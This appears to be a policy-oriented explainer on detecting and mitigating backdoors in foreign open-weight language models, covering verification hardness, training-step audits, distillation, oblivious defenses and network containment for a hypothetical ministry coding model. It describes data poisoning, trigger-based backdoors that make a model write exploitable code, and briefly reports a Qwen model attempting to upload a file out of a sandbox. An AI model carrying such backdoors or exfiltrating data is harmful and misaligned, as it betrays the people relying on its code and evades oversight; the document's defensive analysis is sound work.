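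*Reluplex* also showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Checking whether a given input makes the network violate a property is quick. But no known method always finds such an input quickly, and one that did would also lead to fast solutions for thousands of other problems that have resisted attempts for decades. Individual networks can still be easy to verify.

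Looking for a backdoor is harder still. In a typical safety check, an inspector verifies that every input in some range gets an acceptable answer. To rule out a backdoor, the inspector must determine whether some patch would make the network give one chosen answer for every image, and even confirming a correctly guessed patch is a hard problem. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proves that detecting such a backdoor is a complexity level above the usual verification problems, at least when each pixel of the patch can take only a limited number of values. Unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false, nobody can reduce the problem to a manageable number of ordinary verification runs.

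Wurm stresses that this result and the cryptographic one do not imply each other. Wurm's result is about the worst case and needs no cryptography, but some instances may still be easy. Goldwasser and colleagues show that an attacker can deliberately produce hard instances that look like ordinary models. A fast verifier that approved honest models and rejected their backdoored versions would be an efficient test, so none can exist for the networks in Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem.

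Pham and Sun (2022), in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, describe a way to prove that a network has no backdoor of a given kind. They studied small networks that recognise handwritten digits, and checked whether any three-by-three-pixel patch could make a network read most images as one particular digit. Their program picks five images at random and tries to prove that no such patch works on all five. A patch with a 90 percent success rate would work on all five about 59 percent of the time, so the proof would fail at least that often. If the proof succeeds in well over 41 percent of repeated trials, the program rules out such a patch.

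This took almost six hours for a network with five layers of 50 units, which has about 50,000 weights. DeepSeek's V3 has more than 13 million times as many. The conclusion also does not cover larger patches, patches that work less often or triggers that vary with the image. And in one network trained only on clean data, Pham and Sun found two patches that count as backdoors under their definition. One made the network classify at least 80 percent of images as a 2, and the other made it classify at least 80 percent as a 5.

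A verifier needs an exact statement to prove, and faster computers would not make that statement easier to write. The difficulty is worse for language models. "No short text makes the model write insecure code" is exact enough if one can define insecure code, but it is false of every useful model, because a user can ask for insecure code. The statement would have to separate instructions the model should follow from triggers it should ignore, and cover every kind of harm a supplier might intend. There is no agreed specification of this kind.

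A precise alternative would be to check that the model behaves exactly like a trusted one. For ReLU networks, checking this over all inputs is about as hard as verifying other simple properties, according to Wurm. But a buyer who already had such a trusted model would have no reason to buy the foreign one.

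## What can reduce the risk when absence cannot be shown?

A buyer who can't rule out a backdoor can ask for evidence of how the developer made the model, try to remove any backdoor by changing the model, or limit the damage a backdoor could do. Limiting the damage is the most dependable approach because it doesn't require knowing whether a backdoor exists or who planted it. But it leaves a large gap, because people still use the model's answers, which a backdoor could corrupt.

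### Signatures and training records

To sign a model, a developer computes a checksum of the file and signs the checksum with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed this exact file. A plain checksum on a download page is weaker, since an intruder who replaces the file can also replace the checksum.

A signature proves only who released a model, and a developer that planted a backdoor would sign the model like any other. Jia Tan had the authority to publish xz releases, so a signature on the backdoored ones would have been genuine.

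The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published advice on AI supply chains in October 2025, and the American NSA and agencies from six other countries, including New Zealand's NCSC-NZ, joined a revision in March 2026. The revision, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), warns that checksums and signatures do not cover changes made before publication. It tells buyers to require an AI bill of materials (a list of what went into the model) and suggests audit rights as a contract term. Such a list could reveal that an American vendor built its product on a DeepSeek model, but it is only the supplier's own declaration. Someone who downloads a free model has no contract to negotiate and must rely on whatever the developer publishes.

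Signatures let a ministry that keeps a register of approved versions notice when someone swaps the model file, but they can't stop the supplier from signing a harmful update. They also give no evidence about whether the model contains malicious functionality or whether anyone put it there on purpose. Training records can give evidence about both, but only if the buyer can confirm that they describe the training that produced these weights.

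NCSC-NZ recommends a check similar to binary equivalence, in which users assemble the model from its published components and compare checksums. Retraining rarely reproduces the weights exactly, so an auditor has to accept an approximate match.

### Checking the training step by step

In older schemes, the trainer hands over the training data and a series of saved copies of the model, and an auditor repeats parts of the training. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *Pots*, consider this too expensive for language models and too insensitive to the small weight changes that a backdoor needs. They propose checking individual training steps while the training is still going on. Their protocol, Proof-of-Training-Steps, works as follows:

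1. The trainer and the auditor start with the same weights, *W*.
2. The trainer runs one training step on a batch of examples, which changes all the weights slightly.
3. The trainer gives the auditor the new weights and the full recipe, including the examples in order, the settings, the random seeds and details of the hardware.
4. The auditor repeats the step but recalculates only the last layer or the last few layers.
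5. The auditor accepts the step if the two versions of those layers are close enough:

‖*W*(auditor) − *W*(trainer)‖ < *ε*

The auditor sets *ε* by repeating honest steps and measuring how much the results vary. Recalculating only the last layers works for a single step because each layer's update depends on the old weights, so the last layers come out the same whether or not the auditor updates the earlier ones. This shortcut works less well over several steps, because by the second step the trainer's earlier layers have changed and the auditor's have not.

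Seddik and colleagues tried the protocol on four models with between 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. The dishonest trainer claimed to have used clean examples but had put a trigger in some of them. With a tenth of the batch poisoned, a backdoor that made the models refuse harmless requests worked on 16 to 56 percent of prompts containing the trigger. At that level of poisoning, checking only the last layer revealed the deception in three of the four models. In Llama 3.2, where the backdoor worked best, this check revealed it only when half the batch was poisoned. Checking a few more layers improved detection. A check took as little as a third of the time needed for the training step.

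These were short fine-tuning experiments. DeepSeek's V3 is about 450 times larger than the largest of the four models tested, and nobody has shown that the protocol works for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. The protocol also requires the trainer and the auditor to use identical hardware.

An auditor could save work by checking a random sample of training steps. Suppose a trainer secretly adds one poisoned document to each of 250 steps, and the auditor checks 1 percent of all steps. The chance of checking none of the poisoned steps is 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 8 percent. But one document in a batch of 1,000 is a poisoning rate of 0.1 percent, a hundredth of the lowest rate that Seddik and colleagues tested, so checking a poisoned step might not reveal the document.

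Even a perfect check shows only that the trainer used the declared examples, so poisoned data will pass if it was declared. Someone still has to read the data, just as someone had to read Huawei's source code after a successful build check. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor. That many would be easy to overlook among billions, especially if they contained subtly insecure code instead of gibberish. The auditor should also choose the random seeds, since a trainer who controls them can hide a backdoor in some networks without changing the data.

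This takes much more cooperation than publishing weights, because the auditor needs the developer's data and repeated access to an unfinished model. Alibaba or DeepSeek would be unlikely to give a foreign government either. Seddik and colleagues had a more cooperative setting in mind, such as a supervisor checking a programmer on the same team. A foreign supplier could use the protocol the same way to protect itself from a disloyal employee, which would indirectly benefit its customers.

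### Further training and distillation

A buyer with the weights can change the model without the supplier's help. NCSC-NZ recommends fine-tuning, compression and pruning (removing some of the weights), but says only that these can reduce some poisoning, and that they often make the model perform worse. The safety training in *Sleeper Agents* left the backdoors in place, so a buyer cannot count on further training to remove one.

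Distillation goes further by replacing the suspect weights. The buyer collects the foreign model's answers to many prompts and uses them to train another model. The foreign model is called the teacher and the new one the student. Anything planted in the teacher can reach the student only through those answers.

In July 2026 the San Francisco company CTGT reported that DeepSeek's censorship did not transfer through distillation. *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, posted by the company's founder as cgorlla, describes how CTGT used DeepSeek V4 Flash to teach finance to OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. CTGT then asked the models 152 pairs of questions, each with one question about China and a similar one about another country. One pair compared the famine of China's Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four other AI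 models scored the answers from 0 to 100. On the core political questions, DeepSeek's scores for the two halves of a pair differed by an average of 45 points. The gaps for the GPT-OSS models taught by DeepSeek stayed within one point of the original GPT-OSS model's.

Semafor presented the study as undercutting a major American concern about Chinese open models, but noted that it covered only one pairing of models. The training material was also limited to finance and contained nothing politically sensitive about China. A commenter quoted a passage from CTGT's account that mentions only 220 training prompts. The model could already discuss Chinese history, and a small amount of finance training was unlikely to change how it did so.

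Conmy (2026), in *open distillation of hereditary traits 1*, got the opposite result in a different setup. He took a small Llama model that had learned to predict text but had not yet been trained as an assistant, and trained it on answers from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B to 20,000 ordinary prompts. In a test on subjects that China censors, the share of documented facts the model denied rose from about 1 percent to about 35 percent. Only four of the 20,000 examples touched on such subjects, and removing them did not help. Adding 660 questions about China with honest answers from another model lowered the rate to about 5 percent.

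Much of the difference probably comes from the student models. GPT-OSS was already a finished assistant, while Conmy's Llama model had to learn from Qwen how to answer questions. This is only a guess, because the experiments also differed in the teacher and the amount of training. Other research suggests that clean-looking answers offer limited protection. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) altered two teacher models and trained students only on harmless answers. The students still picked up unwanted behaviour, which appeared in tests with 100 jailbreak prompts.

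None of these experiments tested a hidden trigger. Distillation might not pass on the planted behaviour, because a teacher that never encounters its trigger never produces that behaviour. But a ministry that distils a coding model would naturally use its own projects as prompts. If the trigger is the ministry's name, the teacher will write flawed code throughout the training material, and the student may learn to write it even without the trigger. It would be safer to use prompts without identifying details, check the teacher's answers for flaws and choose a student model from an unrelated developer.

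A buyer who doesn't know the trigger also can't test whether distillation removed a backdoor. CTGT could show that censorship was absent from the student models because it knew which questions to ask. Even if distillation does remove a backdoor, the buyer never learns that it existed or who planted it.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

For a few simple kinds of task, mathematicians can prove that a method removes any backdoor, even one that no efficient test can detect. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare using such a method to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

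The idea comes from a way of correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program is meant to add whole numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, but gives wrong answers for a random 15 percent of inputs. To add *x* and *y*, pick a random number *u* and have the program calculate

(*x* + *u*) + (*y* − *u*)

The two *u*'s cancel, so the correct answer is still *x* + *y*. The program receives three randomised questions instead of the original, and all three answers are correct about 61 percent of the time. Repeating this 101 times with new random numbers and taking the most common result reduces the chance of an error to about 1 percent, even if the program would always get the original question wrong.

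A similar method works for a model whose correct answers are close to a linear function of the input. To estimate the answer for the input that matters, *x*\*, without running the model on it, the buyer picks two random inputs on a line with *x*\*, runs the model on both and extrapolates from the results to *x*\*. The buyer repeats this and takes the median of the estimates. Each input is random when taken on its own, so a backdoor that affects only a few inputs will rarely interfere. Using inputs very similar to *x*\* would be less safe, because a supplier could corrupt the answers for all of them without noticeably reducing the model's overall accuracy.

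This protection loses a lot of accuracy. In the basic version, a model with *n* input numbers must normally be accurate to within *δ*/(20*n*) for the protected answer to be accurate to within *δ*. For example, a model that estimates house prices from 20 numbers must be accurate to within $25 on nearly all ordinary houses for the protected estimate to be accurate to within $10,000. A refined version loses less accuracy if the errors in the real data are random.

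Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for polynomials and for a class of functions that includes short decision trees. The buyer needs to know how the inputs are distributed and that the correct answers follow a function of one of these types, but doesn't need to see the weights or trust the supplier. The buyer can first check the model's accuracy on random samples.

Writing software meets none of these conditions. Nobody knows how to split a request for a payroll program into random requests whose answers add up to the program. The closest practical substitute is to ask several unrelated models the same question and investigate when they disagree. NCSC-NZ recommends this method where the extra cost is justified. Comparing answers is simple for a yes-or-no decision but harder for software, because two sound programs for the same task can look completely different.

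### Limiting what the model can reach

Ordinary network security reduces the damage a backdoor can do (*L* in the earlier formula *p* × *L* > *C*), but not its likelihood (*p*). This is useful because a buyer can test a firewall far more reliably than a neural network.

A machine running a model usually has to answer requests from inside the organisation but doesn't need to open connections to the outside. Administrators can therefore block all outbound connections, as Cohere's sandbox did when Qwen tried to upload a file to Beijing. If an agent needs the internet for its work, administrators can allow only a short list of addresses, but data can still leave through any listed site that accepts uploads.

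The model should also have as few permissions as possible. An agent that summarises email needs to read messages but not send them, and an agent that repairs one program doesn't need the passwords for the others. NCSC-NZ recommends minimal permissions for AI software and separate network segments for AI hardware. If someone triggers a backdoor, the damage is limited to what the agent can reach.

Logs of prompts, answers and commands let investigators reconstruct what happened, provided the model can't alter them. NCSC-NZ recommends monitoring answers for outliers that may point to a backdoor, but a subtle flaw in a program the model writes won't look like an outlier.

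American agencies give much the same advice. In May 2025 the NSA led other agencies in issuing guidance on protecting the data behind AI systems, which made ten recommendations and named the data supply chain as one of three main risks, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025). Digital Watch's *AI data risks prompt new global cybersecurity guidance* lists the FBI and CISA among those agencies. ExecutiveGov reported that the 2026 order against DeepSeek encouraged agencies to monitor traffic, improve logging and control outgoing data until they had removed the company's products.

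Running a model offline, with updates only when the buyer chooses, is the best available protection against someone else controlling it later. These measures don't show whether a harmful function is present or what anyone intended, although a blocked connection attempt may be the first sign that something is wrong.

### A ministry's offline coding model

Suppose a ministry uses a foreign open-weight model to help build a website where citizens apply for benefits. The model runs on the ministry's own machines, without an internet connection. It can read and test a copy of the website's code and suggest changes, but only a programmer can accept them. Suppose also that the model's developer planted a backdoor that makes the model write exploitable code whenever a project names this ministry.

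| Possible harm | Does the offline setup prevent it? |
|---|---|
| The supplier reads the ministry's prompts or code | Yes, unless the material leaves with the finished website |
| The supplier changes the model remotely | Yes, until the ministry installs a new version |
| The model deletes or alters files | Mostly, because it can damage only its own copy |
| The model gives staff misleading advice | No |
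| Flawed code goes into the public website | No |
| A password from the code ends up on a public page | No |

The backdoor works without any connection between the model and its maker. The ministry's name is already in the project, and that is enough to trigger it. The ministry then puts the flawed code on its public website, where an attacker only has to visit the site to reach it.

Code review reduces this risk but can't remove it. If programmers accept 2,000 suggestions a year and 5 percent contain an accidental vulnerability, that is 100 vulnerabilities, and a backdoor that raises the rate to 25 percent would make it 500. A review that catches 80 percent would leave 20 in the first case and 100 in the second, and one serious flaw in the login page may be enough for an attacker to get in. The ministry might notice a fivefold increase. A more careful attacker would add only a few flaws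 a year, and Booz Allen's study found that standard scanners miss many vulnerabilities.

The ministry can make the backdoor less likely to activate by replacing its own name with a neutral placeholder before giving code to the model. It can also send the same requests with and without the name and compare how often the model's code is flawed. These measures would defeat the backdoor in the example, but not one triggered by something the ministry didn't think to remove, such as the name of a benefit that exists in only one country.

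The ministry should treat the model like a contractor it has not vetted. Its own programmers should write the code that handles logins, payments and encryption, or use established libraries for it. The public web server should have access only to the records it needs, so that a flaw in the website doesn't expose the whole database. The ministry should also record which parts the model wrote, so that programmers can recheck those first if someone later publishes a trigger for that model.

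Every coding model makes mistakes, so much of this work would be necessary with a domestic model too, and only part of the cost of reviewing a foreign model's code is due to its origin. But an attacker may know in advance what a planted flaw looks like, whereas they have to search for an accidental one. This matters a great deal for a public benefits website, and much less for a tool that only a few officials can open on an isolated network.
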